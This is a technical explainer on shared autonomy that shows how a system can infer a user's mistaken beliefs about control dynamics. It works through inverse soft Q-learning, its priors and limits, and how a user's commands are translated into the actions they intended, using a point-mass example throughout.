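# Assisting users by inferring their mistaken beliefs about how a system responds

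## Background: commands, beliefs and aims

A person who steers a robot, a vehicle or a game character relies on beliefs about what the controls do, and those beliefs can be wrong. One family of methods in robotics and machine learning treats such mistaken beliefs as a main source of bad commands. A program observes the person, estimates how they think the machine responds, and then carries out the command they would have given if they had known how it actually responds. Other researchers attribute bad commands to random slips or to biases in planning, and some prefer to teach the person rather than reinterpret their commands.

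*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) simulates a small case that shows the problem. A point mass, a dot that keeps moving until something slows it, sits in a square with sides of length 1. The user must bring the dot to a target as quickly as possible using four arrow keys. Each press changes the dot's velocity by 0.01 per step, so presses add up. The user thinks that the keys set the velocity directly and that the dot has no inertia, so that pressing the right key moves it a little to the right and releasing the key stops it.

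In an example along a single row, the dot starts at rest at 0.30 and the target is at 0.55. The person presses right eight times, which takes the dot slightly past the target to 0.58, travelling at 0.08 per step. The person then presses left, expecting three presses to be enough, but the dot continues to 0.94 before it stops. It then comes back, crosses the target at about 0.10 per step, and leaves the square on the left after 34 presses in total. Every press was towards the target, but the dot never landed within 0.02 of it, the distance that counts as arriving.

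### Why a helpful machine has to guess the aim

A machine placed between the keys and the dot could prevent this. In this arrangement, called shared autonomy, a person gives commands and a machine modifies them before they take effect. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use the term more broadly, for any setting in which a person and an autonomous system act at the same time towards shared goals. One of their examples is a robot that stamps boxes while a person wraps them. In another, which fits the narrower definition, a user who wants a particular bite of food from a plate uses a joystick to move a robot arm holding a fork.

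The arm cannot help much without some idea of which bite the user wants. Asking is awkward, because many goals lie on a continuum (where to set an object down, how large a piece to cut), and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explicit communication makes the collaboration less effective. So most systems infer the goal from the user's commands and the surroundings. Many assist only after their confidence in a single goal passes a threshold. In the feeding experiment, a system of this kind took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach that threshold, and it assisted for only 31% of the time.

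Javdani and colleagues improved on this by keeping a probability for every possible goal and choosing movements that help with several at once, such as turning the fork the right way and bringing it near all the bites. Users reached their goals faster and with less joystick input. However, the system is uncertain only about the goal. It assumes that the user's commands are approximately optimal for their goal, so it weighs each goal by how well the commands would serve it. A command that serves the user's goal badly therefore counts against that goal, even if the user gave the command to reach it.

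### From wants and beliefs to key presses

To work out what a competent person would do, these methods describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical account of acting step by step. It has a handful of parts:

- The **state** *s* holds everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. For the dot this means two coordinates of position and two of velocity.
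- The **action** *a* is the command, in this case one of the arrow keys.
- The **real dynamics** *T*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) give the probability that state *s′* follows when the person takes action *a* in state *s*. For the dot, a single next state has probability one.
- The **reward function** *R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) is a numerical statement of what the person wants. It might charge 1 for each step spent away from the target.
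- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

The believed dynamics are the same type of mathematical object as the real dynamics, but the two can differ. Papers usually call the believed dynamics the internal dynamics or the internal model. In the dot example, the person's reward function is ordinary and only the believed dynamics are wrong.

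Nobody presses the best key every time, so the methods need a rule that allows for mistakes. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational policy, under which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

*Q*(*s*,*a*), the soft Q-function, is the value of taking action *a* now and then carrying on in the same slightly erratic manner. The soft Bellman equation ties it to the dynamics, by weighting each possible next state by its probability:

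$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(\gamma V(s') + R(s,a,s')\bigr), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

The value *Q* of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value *V* of the state it leads to. *V* is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the values of all the actions available in that state. This is a softened maximum, always a little above the best single value, whereas an ordinary Bellman equation uses only the best value. *Q* and *V* depend on each other, so in a small task a program solves for both by starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly until the values settle.

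Just before the person's eighth press, the dot is at 0.51 and moving right at 0.07 per step, and the target is at 0.55. This example leaves out the up and down keys and uses a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9. The next-state values are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The person thinks that pressing right brings the dot closer, to a state worth −2, and that pressing left takes it away, to a state worth −4. So *Q*(right) = −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8 and *Q*(left) = −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. The difference is 1.8, and its exponential is about 6, so the person presses right about six times as often as left, or 86% of the time against 14%. The present state is worth about −2.65.

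We can repeat the calculation with the real dynamics, changing only *T*. The dot is about to overshoot the target whatever the person does. Pressing right adds to its speed and leads to a state worth, say, −6, while pressing left starts to brake and leads to a state worth −4. *Q*(right) is now −6.4 and *Q*(left) is −4.6. The percentages swap, so a person with the same aim and the same steadiness of hand would press right 14% of the time.

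Some versions of the rule multiply the values by a number, usually β, that sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person picks keys at random. In the example, doubling β from 1 to 2 while holding the values fixed raises the 86% to 97%. Under the real dynamics, the right-hand key is the less likely press at any positive β, and it becomes even less likely as β increases.

### Running the calculation backwards

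The rule so far goes from wants to actions. A machine that sees only the actions has to go the other way. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people do much the same when they work out what someone else is after. In their model an observer considers each possible goal, asks how probable the actions would be if the agent were planning for that goal, and combines the answer with how plausible the goal was to begin with:

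$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The model was tested against human judgments of animated figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. The middle term is Boltzmann-rational planning, as described above, with β as the noise parameter.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a whole reward function, *R*, instead of choosing from a short list of goals. It searches for the *R* that makes the observed actions most probable. Robots can learn a task this way from demonstrations, without anyone writing down the reward function.

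Both calculations need a *T*, and both normally use the real one. Baker and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has full perceptual access to its surroundings, so that its beliefs match the environment. They sketch a broader scheme with separate beliefs but leave building it for later. In a maze where every move goes where the agent intends, the assumption does little harm. The arrow keys are a harder case, because the person can see the whole square, including the dot, and still be wrong about what a press does. In IRL the assumption is easier to miss, since it appears as a single symbol in the soft Bellman equation. As Reddy and colleagues point out, earlier work took *T* to be the true dynamics and fitted only the reward.

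Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to targets at 0.55 and 0.94, and assumes the person knows the controls. It then observes the eighth press to the right. Someone who knew the controls and wanted to reach 0.55 would press right 14% of the time. Someone who knew them and wanted to stop at 0.94 would still be accelerating, and we assume the reverse figure for them, 86%. This single press therefore moves the odds from even to about six to one in favour of 0.94, the wrong target. The next eight presses, all to the left, seem to confirm this, because a skilled driver would stop the dot at 0.94 by pressing right eight times and then left eight times. The inference starts to look wrong only when the person keeps pressing left after that.

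A machine that used the believed dynamics would correctly have inferred nothing about the target from the eighth press, because the person believed that pressing right was the way to reach either target. Reddy and colleagues therefore keep the same equations but solve for a different unknown. They observe people on tasks whose rewards the system already has, and estimate the believed dynamics, *T*.

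### What people expect moving things to do

Reddy and colleagues took the idea of a simulated user who forgets inertia from a psychology study, *Naive Beliefs in "Sophisticated" Subjects* (1981), by Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green. The researchers showed people still pictures of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord at that point. Many of the drawings were wrong. Some people described the ball as continuing along its arc for a moment and then dropping to the ground. That resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Reddy and colleagues summarise the result by saying that people's judgments are closer to impetus theory than to Newton's mechanics, and they add that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

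That summary overstates the data. Smith, Battaglia and Vul report in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* that only 11% of the 1981 participants showed impetus beliefs. They repeated the drawing task with students, and none of the 32 they analysed showed such beliefs. Seven drew roughly correct paths, one had the ball fall straight down (the drawing closest to forgetting inertia entirely), and the rest drew paths that were wrong in various ways or impossible to classify. The same students did far better when they had to move a bucket to catch the ball or choose when to cut the cord. A model with correct physics and some uncertainty fitted 24 of the 32 better than any of the mistaken rules did. A person using a joystick is also acting rather than drawing, so this counts against applying the 1981 result directly to how people control machines.

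People can still make these errors when they act. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews an experiment in which people walked along a straight path carrying a ball and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. About half missed because they let go directly above the target. They behaved much like the person with the arrow keys, as if the ball would lose its forward motion when released.

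People may not hold one steady wrong theory at all. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, gave 60 people problems about balls and rockets and found that details such as whether they drew the path or picked it from a set affected both their answers and their explanations. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people form their judgments on the spot from cues in the problem. A method that estimates believed dynamics needs those beliefs to stay stable long enough to measure. Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs are stationary, and they defend this for people who have had some practice with a system and still find it hard to control.

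Researchers can explain in different ways why someone repeatedly overshoots a target. For Reddy and colleagues, the person is acting sensibly on a wrong model of the system, and a machine that recovers that model can carry out what the person meant. A rival view is that the person errs for other reasons, such as random noise or a bias in planning. In that case, a program that searches for a mistaken rule may fit one to key presses that never followed any. Anna Rafferty and her colleagues also attribute errors to mistaken beliefs, but they use the beliefs they infer to choose hints and feedback for students, in settings such as educational games. In the overshooting example, the keys would keep working as they do, and someone would tell the person that each press adds speed.

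## Estimating what a user believes about the system

A program that records someone steering the dot collects many triples of the dot's state, the key the person pressed, and the next state. The standard way to learn dynamics from these triples is supervised learning, which fits a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and the key. With enough triples from the arrow-key game, the program learns the real rule, which the person does not know, that each press adds 0.01 to the velocity.

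The list does not include the state the person expected. When the dot was at 0.51 and moving right at 0.07 per step, the person pressed right and expected it to move to about 0.52, but the list records that it moved to 0.58. Reddy and colleagues observe that only the pairs of state and key hold information about expectations, and only indirectly. The person picked a key whose expected result suited the task, so a program given the task can infer the expectation from the choice. The researchers' algorithm for doing this, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that people act nearly optimally for the dynamics they believe in, however wrong those dynamics are.

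### How inverse soft Q-learning works

The system starts with demonstrations, recordings of the person attempting several known tasks. A task is known if the system has its reward function, *R*ᵢ. In the dot example, each target position is a separate task. The person does not have to succeed at any of the tasks.

The program keeps a separate soft Q-function, *Q*ᵢ, for each task, because pressing right has a higher value when the target is on the right. It keeps only one model of the believed dynamics, *T*, for all tasks, because moving the target doesn't change what the person believes the keys do. Both begin as guesses. In a small task, both can be tables, where *Q*ᵢ has a number for each pair of state and key, and *T* has a probability for each combination of state, key and next state. For larger tasks, Reddy's team used linear models and small neural networks. The symbols θᵢ and φ stand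 for the adjustable numbers in *Q*ᵢ and *T*.

The program then measures how well the current *Q*ᵢ fit the keys the person pressed. The Boltzmann rule turns each *Q*ᵢ into a probability for every key. The program takes the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed press and adds these up, so a lower total means a better fit. In the earlier worked example, the eighth press to the right had a probability of 86% under the believed dynamics, which would add 0.15 to the total, and 14% under the real ones, which would add 1.95.

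By itself, this total would reveal nothing about beliefs. The program could raise the value of every key the person pressed, lower the value of the others, and leave *T* as it was. To prevent this, the algorithm makes the soft Bellman equation a constraint. The gap between the two sides of that equation is the soft Bellman error:

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr)$$

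If this error has to be zero everywhere, the program can give a key a high value only when *T* predicts that the key leads somewhere good. The whole problem is then to find

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n,\,\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} -\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \delta_i(s,a)=0 \ \text{for all } i, s, a$$

where *D*ᵢ is the set of demonstrations for task *i*. There is one constraint for every task, state and key, and they all shift whenever *T* changes. Reddy and colleagues therefore replace them with a penalty, and minimise a single cost:

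$$c(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} -\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

A standard optimiser adjusts all the numbers together in small steps to bring the cost down.

Suppose that during this process *Q*(right) is −2.8, but *T* predicts that pressing right leads to a state worth −6. With the reward of −1 and γ = 0.9 from before, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is −6.4, so the error is 3.6. The program can reduce the error by lowering *Q*(right), which makes the observed press look less likely, or by changing *T* so that the press leads to a better state. If the person makes the same kind of press repeatedly, changing *T* fits the data better, and the estimate moves towards what the person believes.

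The constant ρ determines how heavily an error in the Bellman equation is penalized. At ρ = 2, the value used for the point mass, an error of 3.6 adds about 13 to the objective the program minimizes. At ρ = 0.002, the value used for a grid task, the same error adds only 0.013, while making the press look likely lowers the objective by 1.8. When ρ is low, the program can therefore gain more by breaking the Bellman equation than by revising its estimate of the person's beliefs. The rewards in the two tasks are on different scales, so these figures do not show that either setting was wrong.

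### Objections to the approximations

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues called the penalty method "simple but rather inefficient and unstable" and suggested deriving the user model and the fitting procedure from a single optimisation problem, which might make the penalty unnecessary. Another wanted the paper to present the cost function as a trade-off between two aims instead of calling the Bellman equation a constraint, since it is optimistic to assume that the error can reach zero.

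When the discount factor is close to 1, values can be far off even if the Bellman error is small. Rawat and Rust (2026) show this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which compares IRL with a family of methods that economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices and that lead to the same Boltzmann formula. For example, if γ = 0.99 and every value is too high by 100, the Bellman error is only 1. This mistake is harmless because raising all the values equally doesn't affect the choice between keys, but mistakes that vary from state to state can change which key looks best. Rawat and Rust point to work that subtracts the error at one reference state from the error at every other state, so that the fit depends on the differences between values, not their overall level. A penalty for estimating beliefs could use the same adjustment.

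Continuous positions and speeds require two more approximations. First, there are infinitely many states, so the program cannot add up the penalty over all of them. Reddy and colleagues check the Bellman equation only at a sample of states and keys, collected by pressing keys at random in the real system. Second, the program cannot sum over every possible next state inside the equation, so they have the believed dynamics predict exactly one next state for each press. They mention that a program could instead estimate the sum from random draws, which would allow for uncertainty.

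The reviewers of Reddy and colleagues' paper objected to both steps. One wrote that people seem to take uncertainty into account when they act, citing research on how people catch balls, and that random sampling should make the estimates vary a lot. Another complained that the choice of random policy would significantly influence the sample and that the paper didn't make clear which policy it used. The choice matters for the dot because random presses mostly cancel out, and the dot usually drifts out of the square before it gains much speed. The sample then has few states like the one in which the misguided user crosses the target at 0.10 per step, although the user's mistake is most visible in those states.

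### Why one task is not enough

Many beliefs can explain the same key presses. Suppose the program has data from only one task, in which the person tries to move the dot to 0.55. It could infer that the person believes pressing any key moves the dot to 0.55, wherever the dot starts. No press would then count as a mistake. Reddy and colleagues describe this as the degenerate solution that a single task allows.

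Under the Boltzmann rule, this solution is not quite the best fit. If the left and right keys both lead to the target, they have equal values, and the predicted probability of the eighth press is 50%, compared with 86% under the person's actual beliefs. However, a small change to the solution produces absurd beliefs that explain the press better than the actual ones. If the right key, which the person pressed, leads straight to the target, a state worth 0, and the left key leads to the state worth −4, then *Q*(right) is −1, *Q*(left) is −4.6, and the predicted probability rises to 97%.

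A second target at 0.20 excludes the solution in which every key leads to 0.55. Someone who believed that would expect no key to help with reaching 0.20 and would press left and right equally often, but the recordings show steady presses to the left. The second target does not exclude the modified solution. With the dot at rest at 0.40, the person presses right for the target at 0.55 and left for the target at 0.20, and both presses make sense if each key jumps to the matching target. If a third target is added at 0.45, the person presses right for it too. The right key cannot land on both 0.45 and 0.55, and a jump to 0.55 would leave the dot further from 0.45 than it was before. As more targets are added, only a short step to the right explains all the right presses.

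### The action-intent prior

The other remedy is to limit which beliefs the program may consider. Reddy and colleagues do this by assuming that whatever the person expects from a key is something that one of the keys really does:

$$T_\phi(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a^{\text{int}})\, f_\phi(a^{\text{int}}|s,a)$$

Here *a* is the key the user presses and *a*^int is the intended action, the one they would have chosen if they had known the real dynamics. The function *f* gives the probability that a user who presses *a* in state *s* intends *a*^int. If a user believes that the left key moves them down, *f* assigns a probability of one to "down" whenever they press left, and they expect pressing left to have the result that pressing down really has. The program now estimates *f* and calculates *T* from it.

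This leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. On a grid of 49 squares with four keys, a full table for *T* has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while a table for *f* has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784.

The restriction can describe someone who mixes up the keys, but not someone who forgets inertia. With the dot at 0.51 and moving right at 0.07, every key takes it to 0.58 on the next step, because a press changes only the velocity. The person expects 0.52, which no key or mixture of keys produces, so no choice of *f* can represent the belief.

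Where the prior does fit, there may be an easier way to use it. A reviewer asked Reddy and colleagues whether the program could work out the best action in each state under the real dynamics, then count which keys the person pressed where each action was best. If the best move from a square is up and the person nearly always presses left there, then the person believes the left key means up. This shortcut should work when the person has merely swapped the keys in their mind. They still think the same set of moves is available from every square, so they plan the same route as someone who knows the keys and differ only in which keys they press. The full algorithm is needed when the mistaken beliefs change the route itself, as they do for the dot.

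### Tests on simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid, which is small enough that the algorithm doesn't need to use sampled states or deterministic predictions. Each of four keys moves the user one square in a different direction. The reward function rewards moves towards the target, with a large bonus for reaching it and a large penalty for leaving the grid. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, so there are 49 tasks.

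Reddy's team simulated two confused users. The first mixed up the keys globally, in the same way on every square. The second mixed them up locally, in a way that depended on the square. For example, the second user might believe that the left key meant down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Each user acted nearly optimally based on their beliefs. The program received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, and the team compared its estimate of *T* with the beliefs they had given each user.

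The estimates were accurate, especially for the globally scrambled keys, and improved with more training tasks. Using them to translate users' commands helped the users reach their targets. The action-intent prior improved the estimates when the scrambling was global, but its effect varied when the scrambling was local. The reason for this difference is not obvious, because in both cases every believed result is the real result of some key, so the prior doesn't rule out the users' beliefs. Reddy's team say only that the prior's effect varies when beliefs are severely biased away from reality.

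The second test used the point mass, and with it both approximations for continuous states. The program assumed that the user's beliefs had the following form, with *x* for horizontal position, *v* for horizontal velocity and *u* for a press of 0.01 to the right or left:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_{13}v_t + b_{11}u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = a_{33}v_t + b_{31}u_t$$

The vertical direction has the same form, with four coefficients of its own. The program had to find all eight coefficients, each between 0 and 1, from the key presses of the simulated user who forgets inertia. It had 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, and it sampled states from 500 runs of random key presses.

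| Horizontal coefficient | Meaning | Real value | Value recovered from the user's presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁₃ | how far the current velocity carries the dot in this step | 1 | 1 |
| *a*₃₃ | how much of the velocity is left for the next step | 1 | 0 |
| *b*₁₁ | how far a press moves the dot directly | 0 | 1 |
| *b*₃₁ | how much a press adds to the velocity | 1 | 0 |

The vertical values were the same, and all of them matched the user's beliefs. The zero for *a*₃₃ represents the missing inertia, and the two *b* values mean that the user thinks a press moves the dot instead of accelerating it. Since *a*₁₃ is 1, this user still expects a moving dot to travel for one more step before it stops. The person in the earlier single-row example ignores the dot's speed, which would make *a*₁₃ zero.

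These tests show that the algorithm can find beliefs when its assumptions hold. The simulated users held stable beliefs and acted nearly optimally given them, as the algorithm assumes, and the equations could represent those beliefs exactly. All the correct coefficients were also at one end of the permitted range, so the program only had to move each number in the right direction. That is easier than finding that someone underestimates inertia by, say, 40%. The tests also had plenty of data, with 49,000 demonstrations for the point mass, compared with 45 from each person in the same team's later study of people playing a game.

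### What the system has to know beforehand

Inverse soft Q-learning relies on knowing the reward functions of the training tasks. These are easy to write down for a game, but a reviewer asked Reddy and colleagues how anyone would get a person to pursue a prescribed reward function in a real application. Someone practising with a robot arm may care about speed, comfort or not breaking a glass, and the program would treat every input that serves an unlisted aim as evidence about the person's beliefs. The algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy's team found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

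It also needs the real dynamics, at least for the action-intent prior and for carrying out what the user meant. This requirement is easier to meet, because if nobody can supply the real dynamics, the system can learn them separately with the supervised method that fails for estimating beliefs.

The believed dynamics must also have few adjustable parameters. Reddy and colleagues report a limit of seven parameters in their continuous experiments, although the point-mass model lists eight coefficients, and they say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out false solutions. In Lunar Lander, their game for human players, the player lands a small spacecraft using three engines, and seven settings such as engine power and game speed govern the physics. This case was harder still because the team could run the game but had no formula for its dynamics that an optimiser could use. They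 drew 100 random combinations of the settings and estimated a probability for each, so the program chooses among a fixed list of candidate beliefs, as Rafferty's method for students does.

### Beliefs that change during use

The algorithm fits one *T* to everything the person does, so it needs the person's beliefs to stay the same. A reviewer asked Reddy and colleagues why a user in the grid who repeatedly sees the left key move them down would keep believing that it does something else. A user who has learned the controls may still press the wrong keys because they are too slow to choose the right ones in time, in which case their errors would not come from mistaken beliefs.

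People revise their beliefs as they use a new system. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), participants thought aloud while playing games from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles whose rules players have to discover. Across 144 recorded plays, participants accepted 15 conclusions that conflicted with how the games worked and later corrected 11 of them. One player thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its white endpoint was enough. A program that pooled all of that player's moves would fit a single belief to moves based on two different beliefs.

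The recordings also include many moments when participants had no firm belief to estimate. On 79 occasions they said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, and on 57 the goal of the level remained unclear to them. Believed dynamics that predict a single next state for each button press cannot represent someone who has no idea what a button does. However, spoken reports can miss changes in understanding, and these players were beginners, whereas Reddy and colleagues have practised users in mind.

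A user's beliefs may change even after practice, because using other controls can affect what a person expects from familiar ones. In *Motor Skill Learning of a Racing Video Game*, Riley, Feigh and colleagues had people play with normal, inverted and random controls. They conclude that briefly using altered controls can affect a player's internal model of the normal ones, and that inverted controls may disturb it more than random ones do. Someone who moves between two machines with opposite conventions might therefore bring different beliefs to the same machine on different days.

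One response is to keep updating the estimate while the person works. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a shared-control system that does not assume the operator is fully rational or always acts the same way. The robot keeps updating a description of what the person does and adjusts to it. However, that description covers the person's behaviour but not their beliefs. The mistaken beliefs discussed in the paper are also about the robot's strategy as a partner, whereas the person with the arrow keys is wrong about the controls. To carry out what the user meant, a system still needs an estimate of what they expected each command to do.

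### Estimators without the penalty

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that IRL methods still generally assume *T* is the true dynamics. A few methods estimate dynamics from behaviour without using the Bellman penalty.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) does the hard calculation first, by training a set of controllers that can act optimally for any setting of the task's parameters, including false ones. It then looks for the setting that best explains the observed behaviour. Because the controllers are already trained, the program does not have to balance the Bellman equation against the data during this search. The method handles continuous states and agents who see only part of the situation, and it estimates both what the agent wants and the dynamics the agent assumes. The paper's evidence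 comes from a simulated agent whose true parameters the researchers knew.

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) keeps strict conditions but drops the Boltzmann rule. It assumes that a demonstrator takes only actions that are close to the best. If a doctor treats patients in a certain condition with one drug and never with another, the estimated dynamics must make the first drug better by at least a margin ε. If the doctor uses both drugs, their values must lie within ε of each other. The program cannot violate these conditions to get a better fit elsewhere, and it can satisfy them by solving a series of problems that have no false minima to get stuck in.

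They tested the method on hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It took about 2 seconds, and the best action under its estimate was acceptable in every state. The comparison method, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), took 118 seconds, and its best action was acceptable in 56% of states. A second version of the new method returns many possible sets of dynamics instead of a single estimate, which shows how uncertain the answer is. That would be useful for estimating a user's beliefs, but this version took about four hours on a grid of only 25 squares.

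This is weaker evidence against inverse soft Q-learning than it may appear, because Herman's method recalculates the values each time it adjusts the dynamics and does not use the Bellman penalty, so the comparison did not test the penalty. Benac and colleagues also aimed to recover the real dynamics and assumed a competent demonstrator. Their single estimate stays close to the transitions that actually occurred, which is the wrong target when the demonstrator expected something else. An estimator of beliefs could drop that requirement and keep the conditions on values, but those conditions alone allow infinitely many solutions, so it would again need several tasks or a prior. Their method also handles only discrete states that the demonstrator can see in full.

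Theory also supports the need for several tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour determines a model of its environment, within a known margin of error. Their procedure is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. With a key that sometimes fails, the goals might be to have it work more than six times in ten tries, or to have it work six times or fewer. Varying that number and finding where the agent switches goals gives an estimate of how often the key works.

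The estimate improves with the number *n* of steps that the agent can handle in sequence. It also improves as δ shrinks, where δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a key works half the time, the estimate from an agent that reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate on 51-step goals is within about 0.11 of the true probability. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell at about the rate the formula predicts as the agents became able to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers settings where the agent cannot see everything.

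The theorem concerns the real environment because it assumes an agent that succeeds there. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent is instead close to optimal by its own model, the same procedure returns that model. Inverse soft Q-learning makes the same assumption about the user, but this procedure recovers the beliefs without a Boltzmann rule. It does need goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only tries to reach a state on its next move reveals nothing about the probabilities. The procedure also has to set many artificial goals to learn how a single key behaves in a single state. That is practical when the agent is a computer program, but few people would complete so many tasks to have their beliefs about a joystick measured.

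## Translating commands into what the user meant

Once a system has estimated the believed dynamics, it can use them to predict the state the person expects each command to produce. It then works out what each available command would really do and executes the one whose result is closest to that expectation. This is command translation, which Reddy and colleagues call internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

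Suppose the driver of a small vehicle believes that pushing a lever by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the speed, when it really adds 1.0. The vehicle is moving at 2.0, and the driver pushes by 0.5, expecting 2.5. Without help, the speed would rise to 3.0. The system calculates that a push of 0.25 would produce 2.5 and executes that instead. It does the same for the next push, and it doesn't need information about the driver's destination.

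Reddy's team compare this to a technique for robots trained in simulation. *Transfer from simulation to real world through learning deep inverse dynamics model* (2016) observes that a control program that succeeds in a simulator often fails on the real robot, although the gist of what it does is still right. An inverse dynamics model helps by working backwards from a desired next state to an action that produces it. In command translation, the person's beliefs take the place of the simulator. Engineers can run a simulator to see what it predicts, but a person's expectations have to be estimated.

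### The rule for choosing a command

Dynamics can involve chance, so the system compares probability distributions over next states. If the person gives command *a*ʰ in state *s*, the system executes

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T_\phi(s'|s,a^{h})\,\big\|\,T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a)\bigr)$$

where *T*_φ is the estimate of the believed dynamics. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution, *Q*, stands in for another, *P*:

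$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{Q(s')}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. It is infinite when *P* allows an outcome that *Q* rules out.

For example, a robot might move between squares on a warehouse floor. Its "drive" command moves it one square ahead 80% of the time and leaves it in place otherwise. Its "creep" command moves it ahead 50% of the time, and "reverse" never moves it ahead. An operator presses a button that they think moves the robot ahead 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The divergence between what the operator expects and what each command does is 0.04 for "drive", 0.37 for "creep" and infinite for "reverse", so the system executes "drive", whatever the button normally does.

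### When the predictions leave no room for chance

The rule is harder to apply when the real dynamics are deterministic, as they are for the point mass and Lunar Lander. Each command then leads to one next state with probability 1. If the person expects any other state, even a slightly different one, the divergence is infinite. When that happens for every command, the rule can't distinguish between them.

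Small errors in the estimate can make every divergence infinite, even where an exact match exists. On a grid where the keys always work, a user presses left and expects to move down. If the program estimates this belief perfectly, the divergence is zero for the down key and infinite for the other three. But suppose the estimate gives down a probability of 97% and each other direction 1%. Each key leads to only one of the four squares the estimate allows, so all four divergences are infinite. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would fix this case, giving a divergence of 0.03 for the down key and 4.6 for each of the others.

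Lunar Lander has the same problem, but swapping doesn't fix it there. The estimate includes 100 settings of the physics, each of which can predict a different next state, and the single state the real game produces may match none of them.

A working system therefore needs another measure of distance, or some artificial noise in the predictions. If we add the same amount of bell-shaped noise to every coordinate of two deterministic predictions, the KL divergence becomes

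$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert s'_{\text{expected}} - s'_{\text{real}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the spread of the noise. This is the squared distance between the two states divided by a constant, so the system would pick the command whose real result is nearest in the ordinary sense.

It is unclear which measure the experiments used. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) give only the KL rule in their paper, and they do not mention a substitute for the KL divergence in the notes published with their code.

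### A case with no matching command

The choice of measure matters for the dot with the arrow keys. This calculation is not in the paper but follows from the equations for the point mass. The dot is at rest at 0.30, and the person who forgets inertia presses right, expecting it to be at rest at 0.31 on the next step. One step of acceleration changes the dot's velocity but not its position, so every key leaves it at 0.30 on that step and none produces the state the person expects.

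Squared distance doesn't help to choose a key. The right key produces a velocity of 0.01 to the right and a position, both wrong by 0.01, so its squared distance is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. The left key produces the same speed in the opposite direction, which is just as far from standing still, so its squared distance is also 0.0002, as are those of the up and down keys.

The second column below shows the same calculation for the moment before the eighth press, when the dot is at 0.51 and moving right at 0.07. The person presses right again and expects the dot to stop at 0.52.

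| Key the system could execute | Squared distance, dot at rest | Squared distance, dot moving right at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |
| Left | 0.0002 | 0.0072 |
| Up or down | 0.0002 | 0.0086 |

The system now chooses the left key because it brakes. It would also choose left if the person pressed left, up or down. The next position is the same whichever key the system executes, so the keys differ only in the resulting velocity, and this person always expects a velocity of zero. The system would treat the paper's simulated user, who expects a moving dot to travel for one more step, the same way. Giving position more weight than velocity would not change the choice, and neither would a different noise level.

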